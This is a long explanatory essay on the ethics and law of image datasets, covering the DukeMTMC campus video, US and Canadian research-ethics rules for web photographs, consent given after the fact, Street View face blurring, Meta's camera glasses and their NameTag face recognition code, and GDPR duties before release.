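DukeMTMC, the campus video that other researchers kept using after its withdrawal, went through an ethics board. On one day in March 2014, Carlo Tomasi, a computer scientist at Duke University, and his colleagues filmed the area around the university chapel with eight cameras. According to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces*, each camera recorded 85 minutes of video, timed for when students were walking between classes. The footage came to more than 2 million frames showing about 2,000 people. The crowded paths and the gaps between cameras, where people disappeared from view, gave the team the realistic conditions it wanted for testing tracking software. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation paid for the study, which the team published in September 2016.

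Tomasi described the precautions in *Video analysis research at Duke*, a letter to the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle. Posters at every entrance to the recording area explained the research and gave an email address and phone number for anyone who wanted their data erased, but nobody asked. That is weak evidence that nobody minded, since a student hurrying to class could easily miss a poster or not realize what the recording might lead to. The Chronicle reported in *You asked about the Duke data set study* that it could not get a picture of the posters, so it is unclear how much information they gave about who would receive the video. Tomasi did not mention any consent forms.

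Press reports in 2019 prompted the board to investigate. Michael Schoenfeld, a Duke vice president, told the newspaper that the board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data only on request. The team had instead filmed outdoors and put the video on a public website, which Duke took down on 25 April 2019. In his letter, Tomasi wrote that he "genuinely thought" he was following the board's guidance. He took full responsibility for not consulting the board "at critical junctures" and apologised to everyone recorded. He also wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition and had no interest in who the people were.

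The public release did far more damage than the other departure, filming outdoors. Schoenfeld considered outdoor areas of the campus to be public places where anyone may take a picture. The posters were probably easier to miss there than at the door of a building, but the students would have faced little extra exposure if the video had stayed with a few approved users. The public release let anyone get the video, and Schoenfeld said Duke had "no way of knowing" how people had used it. If the team had kept to access on request, Duke would have had a list of recipients to contact.

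Public release also made the offer to delete people from the video nearly worthless, because the lab could delete them only from its own copy. After the story came out, former students and a library employee asked the newspaper how to find out whether they were in the video. The newspaper could not find a list of the people filmed and doubted that one existed, since tracking people between cameras doesn't require their names.

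The case supports prior review, because the board foresaw the main danger and set a sensible condition. It also shows a weakness, because the dataset was public for more than two years before press reports led the board to act. Today's Common Rule makes this kind of gap likely. Boards need not keep reviewing a study once only data analysis remains, and HHS says continuing review ends when the planned collection and analysis are finished. Labs often publish their datasets around that time.

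Canadian researchers remain accountable for longer. Under the Government of Canada's *REB Review*, a set of official interpretations of TCPS 2, researchers may need new approval to share data more widely than participants were told, even after the board has stopped reviewing the study. As a simple safeguard, boards in either country could require a link to the download page, with its access terms, before the page goes live.

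### What boards don't consider

Other approved datasets besides Duke's have caused trouble. *You No Longer Own Your Face*, an *Atlantic* article on Nextgov, also covers a Stanford dataset of customers in a San Francisco café and a University of Colorado dataset of students on its Colorado Springs campus. Both universities said ethics boards had approved the work, but Stanford still deleted its dataset.

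Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist who chairs a committee of board leaders at the US health-care provider Geisinger, told the magazine that boards weren't designed to judge what happens to data later. When researchers observe people in public, she said, a board mainly asks whether the study identifies individuals and whether that could harm them financially or medically. Sharing data isn't research, so it falls in what she called a "weird regulatory twilight zone". Under the Common Rule, boards also should not weigh "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

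The instruction to ignore long-range effects is narrower than it first appears. If a company uses the Duke video to improve its tracking software, and police then use the software against a minority in another country, a US board is supposed to leave that effect out of its review. But if a stranger downloads the video and recognises a student, the harm falls on someone in the study and comes from the data itself. The board is responsible for that risk because it has to check that the researchers will protect privacy and keep data confidential. Duke's board did set limits on access. Other boards could do the same under the present rules, although they would have to justify the limits by the risk to the people filmed.

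Casey Fiesler, who studies the ethics of research on public data at the University of Colorado Boulder, told the magazine that datasets like these should have a gatekeeper who asks what each user intends to do. Ethics boards could make that a condition of approval when researchers do their own filming, but most datasets of web images never go through ethics review.

### Why web images fall outside

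Under the Common Rule, a person is a "human subject" if researchers interact with her to get information, or if they obtain private information from which they could readily identify her. Private information includes behaviour in a place where she could reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded. It also includes information she gave for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect to stay private, such as a medical record. A photograph on an open website usually fits neither of these descriptions of private information.

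Research using a private, identifiable photograph is still exempt if the information is "publicly available". The exemption applies regardless of who made the photograph public or whether the person shown knew. On a literal reading, it covers the secretly taken beach photographs that Prabhu and Birhane found in ImageNet. The exemption also covers pictures of children.

Research can also be exempt if researchers record information so that nobody can readily identify the people, and then do not contact or re-identify them. Blurring would help a lab meet this condition. But a lab has to meet only one of the conditions, and public availability is enough, so people who scrape the web have no reason under the Common Rule to blur anything. HHS recommends that somebody other than the researcher decide whether a study is exempt.

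TCPS 2 is stricter about public information. Research on material in the public domain is exempt only if the people it concerns also have no reasonable expectation of privacy. According to *Scope*, another set of official interpretations from the Government of Canada, people may still expect privacy for information the public can easily get, particularly if the terms of their consent are unclear. Research on material that someone released without authorisation needs a board's approval, because reusing it may worsen the original breach. Government of Canada (2023) similarly advises federal institutions that information that is online because of a mistake, leak, hack or theft should generally not count as publicly available.

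The table compares how the two sets of rules apply to four kinds of project. The entries are interpretations of the rules' wording, and a particular board might decide differently.

| Project | Common Rule | TCPS 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filming pedestrians in a public square and publishing the video with faces visible | May fall outside the rule, since people there can expect others to see them | Needs approval, because viewers could identify individuals |
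| Collecting photographs from public Flickr pages | Outside the rule, or exempt | Exempt only if the people shown have no reasonable expectation of privacy |
| Collecting leaked private photographs from an open website | Exempt if "publicly available" has its ordinary meaning | Needs approval |
| Using another lab's public dataset with blurred faces | Outside the rule, or exempt | Generally needs approval |

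The last row reflects how TCPS 2 defines "anonymous" information. The policy exempts later research on such information, but only if the information never had identifiers. If a lab removes identifiers afterwards, for example by blurring faces, the information is de-identified, and research on de-identified data from a repository generally doesn't qualify for the exemption. This distinction fits the technical evidence, because researchers have matched blurred faces to names.

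People who appear in images incidentally are less protected under both sets of rules. In Canada, a participant is someone whose data or responses are relevant to the research question. A woman on the pavement behind a hatchback is therefore not a participant in a study on recognising hatchbacks, although she would be if the same photograph were used to train a pedestrian detector. Under the Common Rule, the photograph probably contains no private information about her because she was on a public street. TCPS 2 does warn researchers to take particular care with images of places that may carry a stigma, which could include some clinics, but that warning appears in its rules for studies that set out to observe people.

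US rules allow for some change, because federal agencies must re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years with experts in re-identification. A person counts as identifiable if the investigator could "readily" find out who they are. Prabhu and Birhane linked people in ImageNet to their real identities with cheap search tools, so it is hard to argue that a clear photograph of a face is not identifiable. But even if agencies agreed that it is, public photographs would remain exempt.

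### Is a public photograph fair to use?

Defenders of the exemption can argue that anyone can already see a photograph on an open website, and search engines already copy it. Adding it to a dataset shows it only to people who could already have seen it, so a board would be reviewing a risk the study didn't create. They can also argue that review would get in the way of ordinary scholarship. TCPS 2 lists press accounts, films and published recordings among the material researchers may use without review, and it would be absurd for a historian to need a board's permission to read old newspapers.

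This is a good defence of looking at photographs but a much weaker defence of republishing them, because copies in a dataset remain after someone deletes the original. The dataset may also label the photograph or group it with others of the same person. TCPS 2 requires review when researchers link sources in a way that could reveal new identifying information, even if each source is public.

The argument also assumes that the person in the photograph accepted that it would be public. An adult who posts a selfie under a licence that allows reuse has made some kind of choice, even if she didn't have face recognition in mind, but a guest in the background of someone else's wedding album hasn't.

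Philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why publicly visible images can still raise privacy concerns. She argues that people share information under norms that depend on the setting, such as who will receive it and on what terms. In her account, sharing information in a way that breaks those norms violates privacy, even if the information was never secret. A wedding guest expects the couple's friends to see the album, and perhaps a few strangers who come across it. Adding the photos to a permanent collection for training recognition software gives them to different recipients for a different purpose.

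Nissenbaum accepts that a new flow of information can be justified if it serves important values better than the old norms did. A dataset that makes cars better at avoiding pedestrians might qualify. It can also be hard to say what the norms are on a site like Flickr, where many people post so that strangers will look. Someone has to weigh these questions, and under the exemption only the researchers who want the data do so.

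Boards could review web datasets, as Prabhu and Birhane proposed, without requiring researchers to ask millions of people for consent. A board could treat a scraped dataset as one project and ask where the pictures came from, whether the lab had blurred the faces, and who would be able to download the dataset. Both countries already let a single experienced reviewer assess some low-risk studies. A fair compromise would be to keep the exemption for researchers who only analyse public pictures and to require review before anyone republishes them as a dataset.

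Under the official interpretations of TCPS 2, Canadian researchers whose work is exempt from review must still follow the rest of the policy, including its principles of respect for persons and concern for welfare. In practice nobody checks in advance, so compliance depends on researchers knowing the policy and applying it to themselves.

### Uneven boards and companies outside the rules

Wider review would have its own problems, because boards don't all reach the same decisions, and TCPS 2 acknowledges that its guidance can't guarantee that they will. Sensible reviewers will disagree about whether a person on a particular website can reasonably expect privacy. Two labs with the same plan could get different answers, and a lab that expects a strict board might have a partner elsewhere collect the images.

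Companies are a bigger gap in coverage. The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, if that agency has adopted the rule. A company that takes a federal grant for research on people has to comply, but one that pays for its own research mostly doesn't. TCPS 2 covers all research under the auspices of universities and other institutions eligible for federal research money, including projects that receive none. It generally doesn't cover companies unless they adopt it voluntarily, as some private ethics boards have done.

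A university connection can bring company research under ethics review. In Canada, a professor or student who works on a company project should normally apply to the university's board if she mentions her university affiliation or uses the university's resources. This could matter in computer vision, where academics and companies often publish together, but not when a company works alone with public pictures. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M would probably have fallen outside the US rules both because a company made it and because the photographs were public.

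## Can people consent after the fact?

A lab that published pictures of people without asking can still try to find them and ask for their consent. Suppose that two years after the release, it finds a woman photographed outside a clinic and explains the project, and she says she doesn't mind. Philosophers disagree about whether her answer makes the release acceptable, largely because they disagree about what consent is for.

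### Why permission normally comes first

*Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) starts with someone who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a car. If the owner agrees, the borrower no longer has a duty not to take it. Consent doesn't make taking the car right in every respect, since the trip may be trivial and the owner may need it. Similarly, volunteers could freely agree to appear in a face dataset that nobody should build.

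Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that permission only counts if it is given beforehand. If someone steals your property and you later approve, it was still theft. Rights would also protect people poorly if later consent could cancel a violation, because anyone tempted to ignore a right could do so and hope for consent afterward.

*Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) describes a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is good at predicting what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. Sun holds that the surgeon still seriously wronged him. In another version, the patient is upset for years before his anger fades, and Sun finds it implausible that this makes the surgery acceptable.

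Sun's paper is about consent to what others do to our bodies when the stakes are high. A photograph taken on a pavement usually matters less, and the passer-by never said no. Those differences make the wrong smaller, but if the lab needed permission to publish, it still didn't have it on the day of release.

### The case for later consent

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that consent works the same way before and after the event. You can consent to something without wanting it, as when you agree to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant but would prefer your own. On his account, consent expresses an attitude of not minding, which means giving up the right to complain or demand compensation. Someone can take that attitude after the event as easily as before it. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper in a dissertation and asked permission afterwards.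 Chwang had no wish to be cited, but he didn't mind and said so, which seems to leave him no grounds for complaint.

Chwang answers most objections to consent after the fact by showing that they apply to prior consent too. People may remember a past event too fondly, but they can also be too hopeful about a future one. A person may die before anyone can ask her, but then we can judge the act by whether it was reasonable to expect her consent. We already judge surgeons this way when someone has tricked them into believing that a patient agreed. Chwang accepts that later consent may often be too uncertain to rely on.

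That uncertainty grows with the number of people. Suppose a lab has 10,000 people in its dataset and good reason to think that each is 99.9% likely not to mind. If their answers are independent, the chance that none of them minds is:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000

The lab should expect about ten people to object, and it can't know who they are until it asks. Chwang also notes that having no attitude to something is different from not minding it. Even on his account, then, people who have never heard of a dataset haven't consented to it. His defence helps only with people the lab finds and asks.

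In *It's Good to be Autonomous*, Witmer-Rich (2011) connects the dispute to two older theories. John Stuart Mill valued people's choices because they are the best judges of their own interests. On that view, a later judgment could count for more than an earlier one, since the person knows how things turned out. Joel Feinberg held that people have a sovereign right to decide what happens to them, and nobody can decide about something that is already over.

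According to Witmer-Rich, criminal law in Britain and the United States gives later consent no weight, except in a few property cases. In a 1908 Georgia case, a man rode a mule without its owner's permission. The owner let him choose between a whipping and paying, and he paid. An appeal court overturned his conviction, but said later consent counted only for private wrongs involving property.

Each theory explains part of what happens when the woman outside the clinic says she doesn't mind. Her answer is good evidence that the release did her little harm, and a reason to think she has no further claim against the lab. But the lab didn't have that evidence when it published the picture, and she might have said she did mind.

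### What else a late "yes" could be

The woman's answer could be forgiveness, which makes sense only if the lab wronged her. Chwang is open to the idea that later consent is a kind of forgiveness, and Gunderson thinks what people call later consent is closer to forgiveness or approval than to consent.

Compensation is a separate matter, because someone can be glad about an event and still deserve payment. In another of Chwang's examples, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad of the result and still ask the prankster to pay for the ruined belongings. Similarly, the woman might have a fair claim to compensation even if a dataset makes roads safer for her.

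Ratification comes from the law on agents, who act on someone else's behalf. In *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, Harris describes how a contract made in someone's name without their authority can become binding if they later stay silent. This is a poor model for datasets because the lab wasn't acting in the woman's name.

If the lab explains who can download the picture and asks whether it may keep distributing it, she can also give ordinary, valid consent to every later download. Asking late is therefore worthwhile, although it does nothing about the 400 groups that already have the file. She has to be free to refuse, and the lab has to act on a refusal.

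### Deferred consent in emergency medicine

Doctors who study emergencies sometimes enrol patients first and ask for their consent as soon as possible afterwards, which is called deferred consent. The University of Alberta's *Deferred Consent Guidelines and Template* (2023) describes it as a strategy for people who urgently need care and cannot decide for themselves, when waiting for a relative's authorisation could seriously harm them.

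*Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* (Alcock, Blackwood and colleagues, 2026) describes two University of Manitoba studies that sought consent after enrolling patients. The studies tested whether an early brain scan could predict death after a severe head injury or cardiac arrest. The researchers obtained consent for 252 of the 291 eligible patients, more often from a relative than from the patient. Five families refused. The researchers couldn't reach anyone for the other 34, and the ethics board waived consent. Three-quarters of the consents came within seven days.

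Even this practice has critics. *How experience makes a difference*, a study of practitioners in children's emergency trials, describes the objection that patients consent only to the use of data researchers have already collected, not to entering the study. Some ethicists consider the practice dishonest for that reason. Ethics boards still accept it under conditions that most image datasets don't meet.

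The first condition is that nobody can ask the patient for consent in time. A student photographing a street usually can ask people, while a curator who scrapes the web usually can't and may never be able to. In a hospital, researchers can often ask later, when the patient wakes up or a relative arrives. In the head injury study, 54 patients arrived without a known name but only 32 patients ended up with a waiver, so the researchers must have obtained consent for at least 22 of the 54.

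The work must also be too urgent to wait for consent. The Manitoba scans had no direct benefit for the patients, yet the researchers didn't ask relatives who were already at the bedside, because a delay would have spoiled the measurement. A curator who wants photographs of people walking naturally could make a similar argument for taking the picture first, and someone photographing a flooded street to train rescue drones would have a stronger one. But neither has to publish the pictures before asking.

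Deferred consent requires a board to approve the plan in advance. Researchers follow criteria that an ethics committee has already discussed, according to *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research* (2026). A curator who decides alone that consent can wait has skipped this step, and most makers of web datasets never go to a board.

Finally, the patient or family must be able to refuse further use of the data. When the five Manitoba families refused, the researchers left those patients out of the analysis. This was possible because the data had not left the research team, which is no longer true once a lab publishes a dataset.

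Patients and families seem to accept deferred consent fairly well when researchers explain it. Some British parents were shocked or angry to learn that their child was in a trial, according to *How parents and practitioners experience research without prior consent*, but an explanation of the emergency appeared to settle their concerns. The general public is less sure. In a survey of 1,000 Canadian adults, described in *Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials* (2026), 40% accepted alternatives to prior consent in emergency research, 36% said it depended and 23% were opposed.

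A systematic review, *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, found that the practice is most acceptable when the research is low-risk, treatment can't wait and the patient might benefit. Most passers-by get no particular benefit from appearing in a dataset. If nearly a quarter of the public objects even to alternatives to prior consent that could help save lives, a lab shouldn't assume that strangers will accept its reasons for photographing them.

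### Studies that mislead people first

Some psychology experiments also explain themselves only afterwards. To find out who returns a lost wallet, researchers can't first announce that they have dropped it. Under the Government of Canada's *TCPS 2* (2022), a board may allow researchers to mislead participants or leave out prior consent if the study meets several conditions:

- The risk is minimal, and the change is unlikely to harm participants' welfare.
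- Asking first would make the research impossible or impracticable, which means undue hardship and not mere inconvenience.
- The researchers define exactly how consent will differ from the usual process.
- Any plan for telling people afterwards follows the policy's rules on debriefing.

Wherever possible, practicable and appropriate, researchers must debrief participants and let them withdraw their data.

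A set of car photographs with a few distant pedestrians might pass the minimal-risk test. The woman at the clinic door is a harder case, and a face recognition dataset with names attached would probably fail. Curators of web datasets have a better argument that getting consent is impracticable, since asking millions of strangers is more than inconvenient. But the policy allows changes only as far as necessary, and researchers must use a design with fuller disclosure if it can answer the same question. A curator would have to explain why a smaller dataset of volunteers, or pictures without people, wouldn't work.

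An open release also makes it hard to define how consent will differ from the usual process. The wallet researchers can specify exactly what they will hide, from whom and for how long, but a lab that lets anyone download its pictures can't tell people what it is asking them to accept.

The rules on debriefing are the most useful for image research. TCPS 2 advises researchers to debrief people while they can still withdraw, for example before the data is merged or identities are removed. For images, that means before release. The policy also warns that people who never learn about a study can't ask questions or withdraw their data, so ethics boards should look harder at any plan to omit both consent and debriefing.

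A vision lab could follow this model without spoiling its pictures. The student could photograph people crossing a square, then have a colleague give each of them a card with a web address, the time of the photo and a deadline for objecting, set a month before publication. If anyone objected, the lab would delete the picture while it still had the only copy. This is weaker than informed consent because some people would lose the card, and the lab should remove or obscure anyone it failed to reach. But it gives people a real chance to refuse and protects them before release.

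### Notices, opt-outs and search tools

Many image projects have used notices instead of asking people for consent. WILDTRACK, a dataset released in 2017, consists of seven 35-minute videos of people outside the main building of the university ETH Zurich. Harvey (2021) reports on the website exposing.ai that the researchers put notices underneath the cameras, where only someone who walked up to a camera would see them. After watching the videos, he concluded that the vast majority of students didn't know about the cameras or the research. Other researchers later used the dataset for research on surveillance from drones.

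Posters at the entrances, as at Duke, are better because people can read them before being filmed. But someone who reads a poster may still not have agreed to be filmed. Informed consent has to be voluntary, and a student who has to cross the square to reach an exam can't easily refuse. A sign might work if it pointed to an equally short route around the cameras and listed who would receive the video.

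An opt-out requires people to act after the lab has included them. For it to work, a person must learn that the dataset exists, find out that she is in it, write to the lab and get a response. Suppose 1,000 people in a dataset would object to being there. If 5% of them hear about it, half of those can find their picture, and half of the people who can find it write in, the lab receives about 12 requests. The percentages are invented, but any realistic figures would give a similar result. A lab that received 12 requests might wrongly conclude that almost nobody minded.

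Andrews and colleagues, who called FFHQ's opt-out hollow, add that an opt-out makes people responsible for finding their own pictures in datasets that often only approved researchers can open. Access limits protect people in other ways, but they therefore make it harder for people to discover that they need to opt out.

Search tools can help with the first two steps. Exposing.ai, which covers Flickr photographs, mainly helps people who posted the pictures. A guest in the background of someone else's wedding album would have to know whose album to look for. A tool that searched by face could find her, but only by running face recognition on everyone in the collection, and its operator would have to stop people from looking up strangers. Search tools are still useful, because without them most people can't use an opt-out. They work best if the lab runs them privately before release.

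### Taking first and offering redress

The sharpest criticism of after-the-fact removal is aimed at Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, dataset critics who publicised ImageNet's insulting labels. They showed pictures from several face datasets in an exhibition in Milan in 2019 and 2020 and in another in Paris. One source was JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions, which Michael Lyons and two colleagues made in the 1990s. The women had consented to non-commercial scientific research. In an interview, Crawford said that visitors who recognised themselves or someone they knew could have the picture removed, and described this as a freedom that people don't normally have.

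Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, replies that informed consent "makes no sense *ex post facto*". He compares the offer to a promise that IBM made for Diversity in Faces, a dataset whose subjects had not consented. He calls such offers "ethics bluewashing", a term from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In his view, the organisers took the pictures without permission and then presented the chance to object as a gift.

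Lyons also reports that visitors and press photographers photographed the displays, and that JAFFE faces spread through social media, news sites and videos. He noticed this in August 2020, after the exhibitions had closed. Getty Images was offering a photograph of one woman's face for sale, and she was shocked when Lyons told her. He persuaded Getty to take the photograph down after several days of emails and calls, but found it impossible to undo the rest of the spread.

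Lyons has a personal stake, since he helped make JAFFE and the exhibition's creators had criticised it. His own team used to rely on an honour code, letting anyone who accepted the terms download the pictures, but it now vets requests. Still, his account shows how little a removal offer covers. The organisers could take down a picture if a visitor asked, but the women pictured were unlikely to visit a gallery in Milan, and nobody could remove the photographs that visitors had taken.

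### Consent that people can withdraw

Removing someone's picture from a dataset means something different if she agreed to be included. In an example from the philosopher Dougherty, Bethany lets someone cross her lawn and then changes her mind. He has permission until she withdraws it. Similarly, if a volunteer later asks to leave a dataset, the lab was entitled to publish her picture until then, provided she understood what publishing involved. A person whose picture the lab scraped never consented, so asking for its removal is her first chance to refuse.

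Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend getting explicit consent from everyone who appears in a dataset or could be identified from it. Consent forms should be in plain language. For children, the team should ask both the guardian and the child, and leave the child out if the child objects, even if the guardian agrees. The team should hide the whole bodies, clothes and belongings of people who haven't consented, not only their faces, and have humans check the results.

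Andrews and colleagues suggest letting people change their minds through "dynamic consent", in which participants use a website to choose which kinds of research may use their pictures. A board of representative participants could also decide how the pictures are used. At a minimum, every participant should be able to withdraw easily, including without using the internet.

The recommendations are for datasets that test whether vision systems are fair and reliable, which can be much smaller than training collections. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that consent systems require money and staff time, and suggest that small groups share the work through consortia.

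Volunteers also need to know before they agree that withdrawing from a publicly downloadable dataset can stop new downloads but can't recall copies people already have. Sun argues that consent requires more information when people can't take it back, and compares such consent to buying a sweater from a shop that doesn't accept returns. A consent form that promises a right to withdraw without explaining this limit would mislead the people who sign it. A lab that wants withdrawal to do more has to restrict access from the start.

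## What happened when products were released first, and what does the law require?

Volunteers can withdraw more completely when someone controls every copy of their pictures. A company that shows pictures from its own servers has most of that control, which let Google fix Street View after launching it with unblurred faces. Companies that sell camera glasses have less control because the wearers take the pictures and choose where to send them.

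### Street View's first year

Google launched Street View, which shows photographs taken by cameras on car roofs, in the United States on 25 May 2007, according to History of Information's *Google Introduces Street View in Google Maps*. Google had removed photographs of domestic violence shelters beforehand, but it left passers-by visible, including people leaving strip clubs and protesters at an abortion clinic. According to The Register, Google began deleting pictures on request that August, but this helped only people who knew they appeared in one.

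Google announced a Manhattan test of automatic face blurring in a May blog post, *Street View revisits Manhattan* (2008). The work had taken a year because existing face detectors weren't good enough, so the engineers must have started at about the time of Street View's launch. On 10 June, Zhu's *Street View turns 1, keeps on growing* (2008) reported that the blurring now covered all the pictures. Faces in the earliest ones had been visible for up to 382 days.

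Google kept publishing while it worked on the problem. It added 14 cities in the couple of months before the Manhattan test, presumably with faces visible.

The system worked in two stages, according to the 2009 paper by Frome and colleagues. A detector first slid a small window across each picture and judged whether each position held a face or a licence plate. The engineers set it to accept doubtful cases, so it missed few faces but also marked many things that weren't faces. This makes sense for privacy, because blurring a hubcap by mistake does much less harm than leaving a face visible. A second program then used information specific to street pictures to remove the false alarms.

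The system blurred just over 89% of faces in Google's test samples, leaving up to 110 of every 1,000 visible. For licence plates the rate was 94% to 96%. A decade later, Mapillary's *Protecting Privacy in the World of Better Maps* (2019) reported covering more than 99% of identifiable faces and plates in the company's street photographs. Mapillary tested on 2,000 of its own hand-labelled pictures, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

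### Why Google could correct its own copy

People viewed Street View by loading pictures from Google's servers, and few had any reason to save them. After Google blurred a picture, the next visitor saw the new version. Other websites could show Street View through a Google service that also loaded the pictures from Google, so they got the blurred version too. ImageNet's makers could only post a second version and hope that people chose it.

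Anyone could also report a visible face, and Google could then blur it for all viewers. Google still held the unblurred originals, which it used to improve its detector. IT Pro's *New privacy safeguards for Google Street View* reports that Google agreed, after talks with European regulators, not to keep the originals longer than it needed to. According to Google's privacy page, pictures now take at least a few months to appear online after the car passes. The delay prevents viewers from using the pictures to find out where someone is today, and gives Google time to blur them before publication.

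Google could blur only its own copies of the pictures, and visitors had republished some of the most embarrassing early ones on other sites.

Blurring a face didn't always hide the person either. In *Grillo v. Google*, a woman in Quebec complained about a picture of her sitting outside her house with her breasts partly exposed. Google had blurred her face but not her car's licence plate or her address. The court found that these could have identified her, and rejected the argument that she had given up her privacy by sitting in view of the street.

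In Europe, Street View had blurring from the first day, though it was imperfect, whereas passers-by in the US had a removal form and waited a year for blurring. The Register reported in May 2008 that Google had already admitted it would have to change Street View to comply with the EU's stricter privacy rules. Google launched the service in its first European country that July, after it had applied blurring everywhere. Timing may partly explain the difference, since the software was ready by then, but Google clearly expected European law to matter.

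### Camera glasses

Camera glasses look like ordinary glasses but can take photographs, record video and send what the wearer sees to an AI system. Meta sells the best-known ones under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. A light on the front is meant to warn people that the camera is on, but some owners have disabled or covered it.

Meta changed this protection after years of sales. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *Meta says it will disable the camera on its glasses* that tampering with the light would now turn the camera off. Meta (2026) explained its position that month in a published list of questions and answers. By September, the company was saying that a fix stopped secret recording, according to CBS News' *Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others*. That claim seems too strong, because sellers offer accessories that block the light without triggering the detection.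 Meanwhile, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* that Meta was testing a prototype with "super-sensing" features.

Turning the camera off is still a useful fix. If Meta can deliver it as a software update, the fix can reach glasses people already own, much as Google's blurring reached pictures already online. But the update can't recall videos that wearers secretly recorded before it.

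Some of what the glasses capture goes to Meta. According to virtual.reality.news, Meta will not train future models on information that somebody has deleted, but deletion doesn't undo what a trained model has already learned. The wearer has settings for captures, voice and cloud storage, but a stranger the glasses record has no account and so no such settings, even though she is the data subject.

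### NameTag

Meta was developing NameTag, a face recognition feature for its glasses. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add it, possibly within the year. The same day, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, asked federal and state regulators to keep it off the market. EPIC (2026) warned of a "grave risk to privacy, safety, and civil liberties".

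In June WIRED reported that code for NameTag was already inside the Meta AI app, which owners use with the glasses. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta faces backlash after facial recognition code found in smart glasses app* (2026), the app would turn each face the camera captured into a faceprint, a set of numbers that represents the face. It would then compare the faceprint with face data stored on the wearer's phone, in a database that Meta could update. Constantin's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) reports that the app would also save unrecognised faces on the phone. A passer-by could therefore end up in a stranger's face database even if the app never identified her.

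Nobody has shown that NameTag identified anyone. Android Authority noted that the feature did not seem to be switched on, although Meta had added its main components as early as January. According to Constantin, the code is on 50 million phones.

Meta described the work as exploratory and had said publicly that it had made no final decision on face recognition. Sunglass Hut, a retailer, told shop staff in a customer document, *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, that the glasses "do not have facial recognition technology". Constantin reports that Meta said the software WIRED found "does not exist", removed the code a day after the report, and denied that the timing was related. These statements are consistent if Meta meant that no working feature existed, since unused code doesn't recognise anyone. But owners had no way to know what code was on their phones, and the public would probably not have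 known either without journalists who could read it.

Outsiders therefore stopped NameTag before it ran. Meta could delete the code completely because no faceprints had spread. If Meta had switched the feature on and removed it a year later, wearers might have kept the names and faces collected during that year.

### Investigations and restrictions in 2026

In May, before WIRED's report, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, ordered Meta to hand over information about the glasses. Biometric Update's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns* says the inquiry covers whether the glasses unlawfully record people, monitor bystanders or collect biometric data (body measurements that can identify someone).

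Another inquiry concerns who sees the recordings. heise online's *Meta Ray-Bans* reports that contractors in Kenya told a Swedish newspaper they had watched intimate footage from the glasses. Meta replied that its terms of service allow it to share recordings. Investigations followed in Britain and the United States, and Britain's data protection authority was not satisfied with Meta's answer. Those terms bind the buyer, but other people in the footage had not accepted them.

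Australia's government asked its privacy commissioner to investigate after cheap camera glasses sold out at a chain store (Knowles, *Kmart's Smart Glasses have sold out*). In Germany, Hamburg's data protection commissioner said an outright ban could be possible (Carey, 2026, *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe*). No country had banned the glasses outright by August, though TechRadar's *Could Meta Ray-Bans be banned in Europe?* found that a few had outlawed them in certain settings. In October, Kimery (2026) wrote in *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* that regulators were moving from warnings to restrictions. In November, US senators were asking whether the glasses send pictures of strangers into AI training (Komando, 2026, *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI*), a question that would have been easier to settle before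 Meta sold the glasses.

### What European law requires before release

Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, requires the "controller" to put suitable safeguards in place both when planning the work and while doing it. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the personal data, which for a dataset is usually the lab or its university. Which safeguards are suitable depends on the available technology, the cost and the risk to people, so a small lab need not do everything a large company can.

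Article 25 also requires controllers to ensure that, by default, personal data isn't made accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. An open download of identifiable faces seems hard to reconcile with this. A lab that planned to publish first and blur faces only if someone complained would also have trouble explaining what safeguards it had planned.

Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. One of its listed examples is systematic, large-scale monitoring of a public area. The assessment must do four things:

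- describe the planned use and its purpose
- judge whether the use is necessary and proportionate
- assess the risks to the people concerned
- set out the measures that will reduce those risks

If the risk would stay high without further measures, the controller must consult the regulator before starting. A week of video from eight campus cameras would probably need an assessment. The student's photographs of parked cars might not, although one photograph shows a woman at a clinic door, and the GDPR gives extra protection to health information.

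Article 89 of the GDPR and related provisions relax some rules for researchers. They can often reuse data collected for another purpose. They need not notify each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but they must then protect people in other ways, such as by making the notice public. They may also refuse to erase someone's data if doing so would seriously impair the research. Article 89 still requires safeguards, and researchers who can reach their goal with data that doesn't identify anyone must do so. The ImageNet experiments with blurred faces would make it hard for a lab to argue that it needs visible faces to recognise cars.

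None of these articles requires consent. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and a university can often rely on another, such as its public task. The planned revision of the GDPR was under negotiation in October 2026, so these duties still applied.

### The regulators' statement on glasses

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its *Statement on Smart glasses* on 13 October 2026. The regulators warn that camera glasses allow nearly invisible recording, and that people may change how they behave in public because they suspect someone is filming. They name medical facilities, schools and changing rooms as especially sensitive places. They also say that combining the glasses with face or voice recognition poses a high risk to people's rights.

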